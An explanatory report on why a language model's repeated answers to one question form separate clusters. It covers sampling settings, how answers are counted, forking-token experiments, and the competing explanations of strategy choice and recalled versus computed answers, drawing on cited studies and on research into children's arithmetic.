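# Why a language model's repeated answers to one question form separate clusters

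## What answer clusters are and how they are measured

A large language model generates text through repeated random draws, so it can give different answers when asked the same question many times. On many questions, the answers hardly vary, or a few scatter around the most common one. On others, they concentrate at two or more separate values, and each of these groups is called an answer cluster.

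*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) lists one model's answers from 16 independent attempts at a problem about sums of binomial coefficients. The problem comes from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The correct answer is 39. Six attempts gave 0, five gave 501 and two gave 39, while 1, 2 and 251 came up once each. Two wrong answers therefore account for 11 of the 16 attempts. The paper traces the answer 0 to the mistake of treating all the sums as equal.

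### How one question gives many answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each draw affects all later ones, so two responses that differ early can end up quite different.

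The main setting that controls the draws is the temperature, T. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.69 and 0.31, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 0.55 and 0.45. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two further settings that remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds p. All of these settings act on tokens and affect final answers indirectly, so a 60/40 split between two answers generally will not become 69/31 when the temperature falls to 0.5.

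At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so in theory every response is identical, but in practice servers still produce variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which a Qwen3 model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. The texts agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. The server processes requests in batches whose size depends on traffic. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. With software that fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts were identical.

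Temperature 0 is also a poor setting for finding clusters. If one token has a probability of 0.51 and another has 0.49, the program picks the first every time, so answers that continue from the second never appear.

Repeated responses can count as draws from one distribution only if two conditions hold. The first is that the responses must be independent. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) uses the usual method, separate calls with no shared history. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) compares such parallel sampling with asking for several answers in a single response. In a single response, each later answer depends on the ones already written, so the list does not give the frequencies that independent calls would.

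The prompt must also stay fixed, including any instructions around the question, because changing it can change the answers. In the car wash problem, a user wants to wash a car, the car wash is 100 metres away, and the question is whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, ran the problem 20 times under each of six prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the share of correct responses ranged from none to all. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 answered the same question correctly 0, 6 or 20 times out of 20, depending on the surrounding instructions, so only the prompt with 6 correct responses gave a split. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary one-word replies with replies in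 a data format, and the change of format significantly shifted 53% of the models' stable default answers.

### From responses to an answer distribution

Many texts can state the same answer, so the researcher has to sort responses into answer classes before counting them. Each class holds all the responses that give one answer, however they word it. The sorting takes some judgement, because whether two responses give the same answer can depend on the question. Queens is part of New York City, so "Queens" and "New York City" count as one answer if the question asks for the city where Feynman was born, but as two if it asks for the borough.

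The method of sorting depends on the type of answer:

- For numbers and multiple-choice letters, a program can compare the answers directly after removing differences of notation. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, does this with eight responses per problem at temperature 0.6.
- For short answers in words, a program can search for set phrases. The follow-up on the car wash problem used 14 patterns for driving and 9 for walking.
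- For free text, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, use a second language model to judge whether two responses express the same answer.

Errors at this stage can create false answer classes. On a four-option test, one of Althoubi's models appeared to give 20 distinct answers until he excluded responses that his grader could not match to an option.

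Once the responses are sorted into classes, each class's share of the sample estimates its probability. The answer distribution is the full set of these probabilities for one model, one prompt and one group of sampling settings, and its mode is the most probable answer. In the AIME example, the sample mode is 0, with 37.5% of responses, and the second most common answer is 501, with 31%. Semantic entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, summarizes the spread of the distribution in a single number.

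None of these quantities measures correctness. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model gives at temperature 0 and repeats in all 15 further samples. Such an answer forms a single cluster containing every sample.

Repeated answers often form a single cluster. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) paired each of 20 opinion-survey questions with five personas and ran every combination 50 times. In 57 of the 100 combinations, all 50 responses were the same. When the researchers told the model to answer 1 half the time and 5 the other half, it gave the same number in all 200 calls. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) attributes this kind of narrowing to post-training, the tuning after a model's initial training on text, which often leaves one dominant answer. Reasoning before answering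 also narrows the range. On a 500-problem mathematics benchmark, the smaller Qwen3 model in Althoubi's study gave 522 distinct answers with its reasoning mode off and 339 with it on.

### When an answer class counts as a cluster

For answers in words, a cluster is an answer class with a substantial share of the responses. Distance between answers doesn't matter, because "walk" and "drive" have no position on a scale. The threshold for a substantial share is a choice. At 20%, the AIME problem has two clusters, 0 and 501, and lowering the threshold to 10% adds a third, which is the correct answer. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* avoids a threshold by labeling the k most probable outcomes as modes, but this rule can't determine how many clusters there are. For k = 2, it returns two modes even if one answer has 98% of the probability.

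Numerical estimates can be grouped by how close they are to each other. Suppose ten responses put the number of seats in a theatre at 980, 1,000, 1,000, 1,020, 1,050, 1,900, 1,950, 2,000, 2,000 and 2,100. These are eight answer classes, but they form two clusters, one near 1,000 and one near 2,000. The average is 1,500, which isn't close to any of the responses. The number of clusters depends on how close two values must be to be grouped together. A width of 10 seats leaves eight separate values, and a width of 1,000 joins everything into one group.

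Numerically close answers can also belong in separate clusters. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) gave models a short puzzle about a girl with a stated number of brothers and sisters: "How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" If Alice has four sisters, the answer is 5, because Alice is his sister too. A response that leaves her out gives 4. The two answers differ by only 1 but come from different readings of the family, and a chart with wide bars would hide the difference. For exact questions like this one, it is best to keep each number as its own class until there is a reason to merge.

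### Variation within a question, between questions and between models

Researchers also use the word "bimodal", meaning two-peaked, for patterns that involve no split on any single question.

Success rates often differ sharply from one question to the next. *Algorithmic Thinking Theory* (2025) reports 780 runs of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on each of the 30 questions of AIME 2025. The model did well on many of them but only occasionally solved questions 10 and 12. A chart of such success rates can have one peak near 100% and another near zero, but each point in it stands for a different question. The difference can be more extreme even between versions of one puzzle. Nezhurina and colleagues tested GPT-4, now an old model, on four versions of the Alice puzzle that differed only in the numbers, with 60 trials per version. Its success rate was close to 1 on one version and close to 0 on another.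 Pooling the responses to those two versions would give roughly half right and half wrong, which could be mistaken for an even split on one question.

Separately trained models can differ just as sharply. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size on an addition task, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. At many sizes, the models split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. Because each model contributes only one accuracy figure, this result has no direct bearing on the answers of a single trained model, whose weights are fixed.

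In the rest of this report, "answer cluster" refers only to responses generated with the same model, question and prompt, where only the random draws differ.

### The mixture formula and its limits

A natural way to describe a distribution with several clusters is as a mixture. Something hidden, written z, takes one of several values in each response, and the answer then depends on that value. For a question q and an answer a:

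p(a | q) = Σ p(z | q) × p(a | q, z), summed over all values of z

Here p(z | q) is the probability of the hidden value z given the question q, and p(a | q, z) is the probability of the answer a given both. The hidden value might be a solution method, a choice between recall and calculation, or an early word in the response.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where z is visible. The question asks for the current British head of state. A response that first states the year as 2021 names Queen Elizabeth, and one that states 2024 names King Charles. To use invented figures, suppose the model writes 2021 with probability 0.3 and 2024 with probability 0.7, then names Queen Elizabeth in 95% of the 2021 responses and 5% of the 2024 responses. The total probability of Queen Elizabeth is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32. Bigelow and colleagues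 estimate such sums from real output by replacing a token in a response with each probable alternative, generating many continuations, and weighting the resulting answers by the probabilities of the text that led to them.

The formula fits every distribution, so it does not explain anything by itself. It holds even if z is simply the answer. More realistic choices of z can also be impossible to tell apart from the answers alone. Suppose a model answers 12 half the time and 15 half the time. It might choose with equal probability between two methods, one that always gives 12 and one that always gives 15. It might use a single method that gives each number half the time. Or it might choose with equal probability between a method that gives 12 nine times in ten and 15 otherwise, and a method that does the reverse. All three produce the same answer distribution, so sampling more answers would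 not distinguish them.

Evidence about the cause has to come from elsewhere, such as the written working or a deliberate change to the prompt or the text. The token replacements provide such evidence because the researcher sets the value of z and observes the effect. They establish that the year determines the answer, but they don't explain why the model gave both years a substantial probability.

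### How many samples are needed

Small samples can miss clusters. If a cluster holds a share s of the probability, the chance that n independent responses all fall outside it is (1 − s)^n. Ten responses miss a cluster with a 20% share about 11% of the time (0.8^10), and fifty responses miss one with a 5% share about 8% of the time.

| True share of the cluster | Missed by 10 samples | Missed by 20 samples | Missed by 50 samples | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
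|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 1% | under 0.1% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 299 |

These figures are for a single appearance, which is weak evidence that a cluster exists. A 20% cluster has a 38% chance of appearing at most once in ten responses. The 15 samples used to define a self-consistent error are also limited, and would miss a second answer with a 5% share almost half the time.

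A small sample also can't reliably show which cluster is larger. In the AIME example, the gap between six responses and five is about 0.3 standard errors, so 501 could easily come first in a fresh set of 16. The leading answer's measured share also tends to be too high, because the researcher uses the same responses to pick the leader and to measure its share. If two answers each have a true probability of 50%, the more frequent one in a sample of ten will have an average share of about 62%. Wang and colleagues correct for this by choosing the leading answer on one set of responses and measuring its share on another.

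### Five explanations

With enough samples, researchers can show that a distribution of answers has two clusters, but this doesn't explain why the clusters form. More than one of the following explanations may apply to the same question.

- The model solves the problem by different strategies in different responses, and each strategy tends towards its own answer.
- In some responses the model reproduces an answer that was frequent or closely matched in its training text, and in others it works the answer out.
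- The model calculates only approximately, and its mistakes fall on particular wrong values, such as a total that is off by exactly 100 after a missed carry.
- The model is uncertain which of several answers is right, and sampling returns each of them in rough proportion to its probability.
- The format of the question, or the way researchers sort and count the responses, produces peaks that do not reflect how the model handles the problem itself.

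## The view that clusters come from different solution strategies

On this view, each response follows one strategy for solving the problem, and each strategy tends to produce its own answer, so each cluster corresponds to one strategy. In the mixture formula, the hidden value z is the strategy, and each weight is the share of responses that use that strategy.

Suppose a model is asked for the final price after a shop raises a $100 price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. Applying the changes in turn gives $120 and then $96. Adding the percentages gives a net change of zero, so the final price is $100. If the model uses the first method in 70% of its responses and the second in 30%, and makes no arithmetic errors, its answers form two clusters with nothing between them. The average answer is $97.20, which neither method gives.

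The AIME problem about binomial coefficients may be a real example of this, because a response that treats all the sums as equal can reach the common wrong answer, 0, without making an arithmetic error.

### Evidence from children's addition

Psychologists met the same issue before language models existed. From the early 1970s, many accepted the "min model" of how first and second graders add small numbers. "Min" is short for "minimum" and refers to the smaller of the two numbers. According to the model, a child solves 3 + 6 by starting at 6, the larger number, and counting up three steps: 7, 8, 9. The smaller number determines how many steps the child counts, so solution times should rise linearly with it. They did, both for groups and for individual children, in Europe and North America.

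Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, describes his 1987 test of the model. He timed young children on simple additions, as others had done, but also asked them how they had solved each problem. Averaged over all trials, the times again rose in a straight line with the smaller of the two numbers. But the children described five approaches, and most reported using at least three. Counting up from the larger number accounted for only 36% of trials.

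He then separated the times by reported strategy. On trials where children said they had counted up from the larger number, the min model explained 86% of the variance in solution times, more than in the pooled data. For each of the other strategies, it explained less than 40%. The pooled data had therefore supported a model that was wrong for almost two thirds of the trials. The original article appears in his *Selected Publications from 1976 to 1995* as *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies*.

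That study measured times, so it can't show that strategies produce clusters of answers. Siegler's account of multiplication comes closer, because in it the method determines which wrong answers are likely. Children who can't recall a product often use repeated addition, such as adding eight fours to work out 8 × 4. Adding one four too few gives 28, adding one too many gives 36, and a small addition mistake might give 33. However, children make the same types of error most often when they retrieve a product from memory, and adults make them under time pressure. Siegler attributes this to children learning to associate a problem with the answers they have given to it, including the wrong ones. An answer of 28 therefore doesn't show which method a child used.

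Siegler also built a computer simulation of how children choose between methods. For each problem, the program draws a strategy with probability proportional to its strength, which depends on how fast and accurate the strategy has been on that problem and on others. It then uses the strategy to produce an answer, so the simulation is a mixture in the sense of the formula. Its weights differ from problem to problem, as children's choices do. On 9 + 1, young children often count up from the larger number, which takes one count instead of the ten needed to count from one. On 5 + 5, counting up still takes five counts, and they more often count from one.

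If language models select methods in a similar way, changing the numbers in a question should change the sizes of the clusters. GPT-4's very different success rates on versions of the Alice puzzle are consistent with this prediction, but also with other explanations.

### How an early word can settle the method

Each token a language model writes affects the ones that follow, so a response can follow one method without the model having planned it. A response to a geometry problem that starts with "Let x be the length of" will probably continue with algebra, while one that starts with "Reflect the point across" will probably continue with a geometric argument. A random draw between two openings can therefore divide the responses into groups that solve the problem in quite different ways.

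Bigelow and colleagues compare this with human speech. A person who starts a story and accidentally says that Billy woke up in a "hole" instead of a "hotel" is unlikely to change the story to match, but a language model might. They suggest that people usually have some intention before they speak, whereas a model determines what comes next as it writes. They also acknowledge that a model that reasons in a hidden chain of thought before answering may differ in this respect.

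The model processes the whole question before it writes anything, so its internal state may already favor one method, and the opening words may reflect that method rather than determine it. If so, replacing an early word with a probable alternative should make little difference to the final answer, whereas it should often change the answer if the early word determines the method.

### Resampling a response token by token

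The experiment in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* makes such replacements throughout a response. It has four steps:

1. The researchers generate one response, called the base path, by always taking the most probable token. They record the probabilities of the alternatives at each position.
2. At each position, they take every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten tokens. They put each one in place of the original and have the model continue from there 30 times.
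3. A second language model extracts the final answer from each continuation.
4. The researchers combine the answers into an outcome distribution for that position, which shows how probable each final answer still is at that point in the text.

The outcome distribution at position t follows from the mixture formula, with the token w as the hidden value:

o(t) = Σ p(w | text before t) × o(t, w)

Here o(t, w) is the distribution of final answers after the model has written w at position t. Suppose, as an invented example, that two tokens are possible. The first has a probability of 0.6 and leads to the answer 12 in 90% of continuations. The second has a probability of 0.4 and leads to 12 in 10% of them. Before the model samples a token, the probability of 12 is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the base path contains the first token, the probability jumps to 0.9 after it. A position where the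 probability jumps like this is a fork, and the token there is a forking token.

To find such jumps automatically, Bigelow and colleagues measure the Euclidean distance between each outcome distribution and the one at the start of the response. A statistical model then divides the series of distances along the response into segments and fits a straight line to each. It compares the probability that the series has no abrupt change with the probability that it has at least one. The researchers accept a change when the second probability is more than nine times the first.

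This method only detects changes along the base path, so it misses tokens that would have changed the likely answer but that the model didn't write. The researchers therefore use a second measure, the survival rate. At each position, they add up the probabilities of all alternative tokens whose outcome distribution differs from that of the original token by more than 0.6. With two possible answers, a distance of 0.6 is a move from 50/50 to about 92/8, so only large changes count. The survival rate is the chance of reaching the end of the response without drawing any of these tokens. Small risks add up, so a response with a 4% risk at each of 20 positions has a survival rate of about 44%.

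Bigelow and colleagues applied both measures to GPT-3.5, now an old model, using 30 questions from each of seven tasks. Resampling took about a million tokens per response.

| Task | What the model has to do | Responses with an abrupt change | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Answer yes or no about the state of a coin | 0% | 20% |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 30% |
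| AQuA | Solve word problems with answer options | 30% | 33% |
| GSM8k | Solve word problems without answer options | 27% | 18% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 13% |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that combine several facts | 32% | 26% |
| StoryCloze | Write a story that reaches one of two given endings | 7% | 27% |

Abrupt changes are common on most of these tasks, so single tokens can determine the final answer. Most responses without an abrupt change favored one answer throughout.

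The survival rates are harder to interpret. On CoinFlip, no response had an abrupt change, yet the average chance of avoiding every diverting token was only 20%. If a model has an 80% chance of producing a token that sharply changes its answer, its answers should be mixed from the start. The low survival rate may be partly due to how the researchers weight the continuations. Continuations sampled from a model already appear in proportion to their probabilities. Weighting them by probability again lets one or two very probable texts dominate a set of 30, which can make two similar distributions look far apart. The abrupt changes are somewhat safer evidence, because the researchers test for a shift that persists over many positions.

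### What the forks decide

A token can determine the answer without determining the method. One HotpotQA question requires the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. At the start of the response, the most probable final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. At the 34th token, the response named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and the outcome distribution concentrated on her. The model's plan was to identify the actress and then use her name to answer the question, which it could have done with either name.

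In a physics question, the distribution stayed mixed for most of the response and collapsed only when the model wrote its answer, 9.8 metres per second squared. At that point, the digit 9 had a probability of 54% and the digit 8 had 29%. The equation the model had written in the sentence before works out to 8.9, which is the correct option. The working was identical whichever digit came next, so a difference in strategy can't explain why the answers split.

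Some forks fall on punctuation. In a word problem about electricity use, the leading answer was $3,528 or $504 depending on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by" after "weekly consumption". Neither token seems to express a method. However, the two wrong answers are exactly 168 and 24 times the correct answer, $21, and there are 168 hours in a week and 24 in a day. The parenthesis may therefore have affected which unnecessary multiplication the model did next. This would be a difference in procedure, although a reader couldn't tell from the forking token alone.

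The table is also hard to explain on the strategy view. Abrupt changes were most frequent on LastLetter, where 63% of responses had one. These questions have really only one method, which is to join the last letters of the given names. For example, Forrest, Juanito, Allan and Candice give "tone". The two sets of mathematical word problems leave more room for different methods, but only 27% and 30% of those responses had an abrupt change. If most forks were choices of strategy, abrupt changes should be more frequent on the word problems than on LastLetter.

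The position of the forks gives a similar result. A choice of method should come early, before most of the reasoning. LastLetter had many early forks, but on HotpotQA and both sets of word problems, most came in the middle of the response, where they may correspond to individual reasoning steps. Three tasks also had many forks near the end, when the model has little left to decide except the answer.

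These results support the claim that responses become committed at particular points and then continue consistently. They give much less support to the claim that the commitment is to a strategy. The base path can also end at an answer that most continuations from the start would not reach. In both the actress question and the electricity problem, the correct answer was the most probable at the start but disappeared later in the path.

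### Identifying and counting strategies

Testing the strategy view directly requires sorting responses by method as well as by answer. *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this for randomly chosen AIME problems. The researchers generated 500 responses to each problem with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and sorted them in two ways. One used a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The other used OpenAI's o3, a stronger reasoning model, to group the responses by strategy.

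Either way, one strategy accounted for far more responses than all the others combined, and often for over two thirds of the total. Wu and colleagues call this strategy-selection bias, which they define as a large departure from equal use of all strategies. The term doesn't imply wrong answers, since a model that always chose the most reliable strategy would have the largest possible bias.

In a further test with 100 responses per question, the smaller model spread its responses less evenly across strategies than GPT-4.1-mini, a stronger model. Its distance from an equal spread was 0.138 on AIME 2024 and 0.112 on AIME 2025, compared with 0.089 and 0.074 for GPT-4.1-mini. Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker models rely more on the solution patterns most common in their training text. If so, stronger models should vary their methods more, but their answers need not vary more, because they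 also carry out each method more reliably.

When one strategy accounts for about two thirds of the responses and the two largest clusters are of similar size, the choice of strategy can't fully explain the clusters. In the AIME problem about binomial coefficients, no answer had more than 6 of the 16 responses. A strategy used in two thirds of the responses would cover about 11 of them, so it would have to lead to at least two different answers. However, the attempts at that problem came from another model, which may have used strategies more evenly.

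The number of strategies also depends on how finely the researcher divides them. Wu and colleagues use a coarse definition and a fine one. For the coarse definition, they ask a model to list the general approaches to a problem without calculating anything. For the fine definition, they split sample responses into steps and arrange them as a tree with the question at its root. Identical steps from different responses become a single branch, and each sequence of steps that several responses share counts as a strategy. Two responses that both use algebra have the same coarse strategy, but their fine strategies can differ if they set up the equation differently.

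Dividing strategies very finely makes the strategy view true by definition. If one wrong step counts as a new strategy, every wrong answer will have its own strategy. To avoid this, researchers need to define the strategies without looking at the answers, and preferably before the mistakes occur.

The same paper's formal definition of a strategy groups only correct solutions, so every strategy leads to the same answer and no mixture of strategies could produce two clusters. In practice, however, the researchers grouped all 500 responses. Many of these were probably wrong, since GPT-4o-mini's most frequent answer was correct on only 10% of the AIME 2024 problems.

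### Do strategies exist inside the model?

Labels based on written working can also be wrong because the text may not describe what the model computed. Children's accounts can be wrong too. In a later study that Siegler describes, some four- and five-year-olds said they had counted from one even though they had audibly started from the larger number.

*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) looked for strategies in the internal activity of eight open models. Each model wrote one solution to each of 3,800 mathematics problems from five collections. The researchers then fed each problem and its solution back through the model. For each component, they measured how active it was during the reasoning and combined this with how sensitive the model's predictions were to the component's weights. A program grouped the solutions by these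 measurements alone, separately for each model and collection.

Two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, then examined five typical solutions from each of the 225 groups. A group passed if at least four of the five followed the same specific approach, such as checking a finite list of cases. A label that only repeated the topic didn't count. The two judges passed 82% and 77% of the groups, compared with 6% and 11% of control sets made up of solutions from different groups.

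The groups were only weakly separated. The silhouette score compares each item's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. A score of 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The average here was 0.204, with a range from 0.123 to 0.323. Every grouping scored higher than all 200 random groupings of the same sizes, so the structure is real, but many solutions lie between approaches. These results give only weak support for treating strategies as a short list of separate alternatives.

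Differences in wording can also be mistaken for differences in method. When Goudarzi and colleagues grouped the same solutions by their text, 82% of the groups consisted mainly of one topic, compared with 37% when they used the internal measurements. The text-based groups largely reflected the vocabulary of algebra or probability. Repeated responses to one question all share a topic, but differences in notation, length or layout could distort text-based grouping in the same way.

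A final experiment tested whether changing the approach affects the internal activity more than changing the wording. The researchers wrote 280 prompts for 50 problems: 50 originals, 100 paraphrases and 130 requests for a particular valid approach. They set two criteria for each model. The requested approaches had to fall into two or more groups on at least 50% of the problems, and at least 70% of the paraphrases had to stay in the same group as the original.

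Seven of the eight models met both criteria. Requested approaches fell into different groups on 60% to 96% of the problems, and in those seven models 70% to 84% of paraphrases stayed in the original group. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 96% on the first measure but only 48% on the second, so its internal activity also changed a great deal with the wording.

For some models, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two percentages measure different things. The first counts a problem if any two of its approach requests fall into different groups, and a problem had 2.6 requests on average. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 72% of paraphrases stayed in the original group. If each request for a new approach independently had the same chance of staying there, two requests would both stay 52% of the time (0.72²), and three would all stay 37% of the time (0.72³). Changes of wording alone could therefore split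 up to 48% of the problems with two requests and up to 63% of those with three. The observed figure was 64%, which is hardly higher. For Ministral-8B, the same calculation gives at most 33% and 45%, and the observed figure was 94%. An effect of approach beyond wording is therefore clear in Ministral-8B but doubtful in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

These findings are also not direct evidence about answer clusters, because Goudarzi and colleagues generated only one solution per prompt and always took the most probable token. Their results suggest that models can solve a problem by different approaches when prompted to use them. They don't show that randomly sampling answers to one fixed prompt produces the same variety, or that the approaches lead to different answers.

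### When different methods give different answers

Correct methods all give the same answer to a question with one exact answer. If a model solves an equation by factoring in half its responses and by the quadratic formula in the other half, and makes no mistakes, its answers form only one cluster. A mixture of strategies can produce several clusters on such a question only if at least one strategy often gives the same wrong answer.

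The mixture formula shows that this condition is demanding. Suppose a model uses one method in 60% of responses and is right 95% of the time with it, and uses another method in the other 40% and is right 90% of the time. The correct answer then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 93%. All wrong answers together have 7%, so none of them could form a cluster at a threshold of 10%.

Now suppose the second method is much worse and the model uses it in 30% of responses. For a wrong answer to make up 20% of all responses through this method alone, the method has to produce that answer at least two thirds of the time. A high error rate isn't enough, because 30 wrong responses could give 30 different answers and add no cluster.

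Wu and colleagues make the usual assumption that a strategy which needs more tokens has a higher error rate, because every step carries some risk and the errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes 10 steps correctly about 82% of the time and 30 steps about 55% of the time. But a random error can occur at any of the 30 steps and take many forms, so the wrong answers will tend to scatter. They will gather at one value only if something about the calculation makes a particular error likely, which is a separate explanation from the choice of strategy.

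Wu and colleagues treat a strategy as more complex when its answers vary more. To improve accuracy, they prompt the model to use each strategy in turn, measure the entropy of the resulting answers, and discard the strategies whose answers vary most. This filter would be pointless if every strategy had a single typical answer. In one comparison, adding it raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 20.0% to 23.3%, which is one more question out of 30, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

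The strategy view is most convincing when the mistake is built into the method. Adding percentages that apply to different amounts always gives $100 in the shop example, and leaving Alice out of the count always gives one sister too few. A model can follow such a method without a slip and still get the same wrong answer each time. These methods also tend to be shorter than the correct one, so the assumption that longer strategies are less reliable fails for them.

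Sound methods can disagree when a question asks for an estimate. A response might estimate the number of seats in a theatre by multiplying rows by seats per row, or by dividing the floor area by the space that one seat needs. These methods depend on different guesses and could easily lead to 1,000 and 2,000, so responses that use different methods can form two clusters even though neither method contains a mistake. The clusters will stay separate only if estimates from the same method vary much less than the difference between the methods. If one response assumes 20 rows and another assumes 40, the first method alone will cover the whole range.

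## The view that a remembered answer competes with a computed one

Training text contains many well-known questions with their answers. When a new question looks like one of them, a model may reproduce the old answer or work out an answer from the new question. If it reproduces the old answer in some responses and works one out in others, its answers can form two clusters.

One well-known riddle offers a choice of three doors. The first leads to a room on fire, the second to an assassin, and the third to a lion that hasn't eaten in three years. The third door is the safest, because the lion must have starved. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the riddle so that the first room is empty and the lion has gone only three days without food. The first door is now the safest, but a model that reproduces the familiar answer will still choose the lion.

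In the mixture formula, the hidden value is now whether a response recalls its answer or computes it. If r is the share of responses that recall, then:

p(a | q) = r × p(a | q, recall) + (1 − r) × p(a | q, computation)

Suppose r is 0.4, recall always gives the old answer, and computation gives the correct answer 90% of the time. On the altered riddle, the lion's door gets at least 40% of the responses and the correct door gets 54%, so there are two clusters. On the original riddle, recall and correct computation both give the third door, which gets 94% of the responses, so there is only one cluster. This is why researchers usually study recall by altering familiar problems. Two clusters can also form on an unaltered question, but only if the remembered answer is wrong or the computation often goes wrong in the same way.

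### What a model can remember

A model can carry an answer over from training in at least three ways:

- It can recall the exact item, because the question and its answer appeared in the training text.
- It can favor an answer that is frequent in general, such as a common word over a rare one, even if the question gives no reason to.
- It can recall the answer to a similar question, as in the altered riddle.

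In the car wash problem, for example, the answer "walk" may come from similar questions, since walking is the sensible choice in most questions about travelling 100 metres.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, reserve the word "memorization" for nearly word-for-word reproduction, which usually survives only small changes to the text. They treat broader learned associations separately, because these survive paraphrasing. They also distinguish two ways training can spoil a test. The test questions may be in the training text, or the model may have seen so many questions of the same type that it can answer a new one from a familiar pattern. Rewording a question can expose exact recall but may leave a broader association intact.

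Where the training text gives conflicting answers to one question, both clusters can come from recall, which is a case for the uncertainty explanation.

### Making a familiar puzzle easy

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers in each to make the answer obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. Can all of them end up the same color? The answer is no, and the proof takes some mathematics. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the answer is yes, because each purple one can meet a yellow one, turning both maroon.

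Every model did worse on the easy versions. Four people also read the solutions and counted wrong answers whose solution was nearly identical to that of the original puzzle:

| Model | Correct on the original puzzles | Correct on the easy versions | Old solution returned for the easy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 37.1% |
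| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 32.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 25.8% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 20.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 14.4% |

These are all older models. Near-copies of the old solution make up 28% to 60% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. Many of the other wrong answers contain some material from the original puzzle.

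Counting wrong answers misses some cases of recall, because a remembered solution can also lead to a correct answer. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes to the easy chameleon puzzle, but it used the mathematical argument from the original puzzle instead of the simple pairing.

Malek and colleagues moved 64 of the easy problems to new settings, keeping the logic the same, to check whether the models could solve them at all. For example, the chameleons became fans of three football clubs. All nine models in this comparison did better on the new versions than on the ones that resembled the famous puzzles. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52% and o1 from 50% to 59%, so the resemblance caused some of the failures. The newer o3 gained less, from 75% to 80%, or about three puzzles. Two of the tested models also drafted the new versions, which may have been worded more clearly.

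### Altered riddles and repeated answers

Fascendini and colleagues tested nine models, including the more recent GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 riddles and 30 altered versions. They collected ten independent responses to each at temperature 1, without extended reasoning. The models averaged 84.9% accuracy on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. The 100 human participants did better on the altered versions, scoring 80.5% on them and 50.5% on the originals.

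In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the reasoning assumed a trick that was no longer there. These errors made up about 45% of all responses to those riddles. The researchers classified the errors by type of reasoning, not by the specific wrong answer, so the share that repeated the old answer may be lower.

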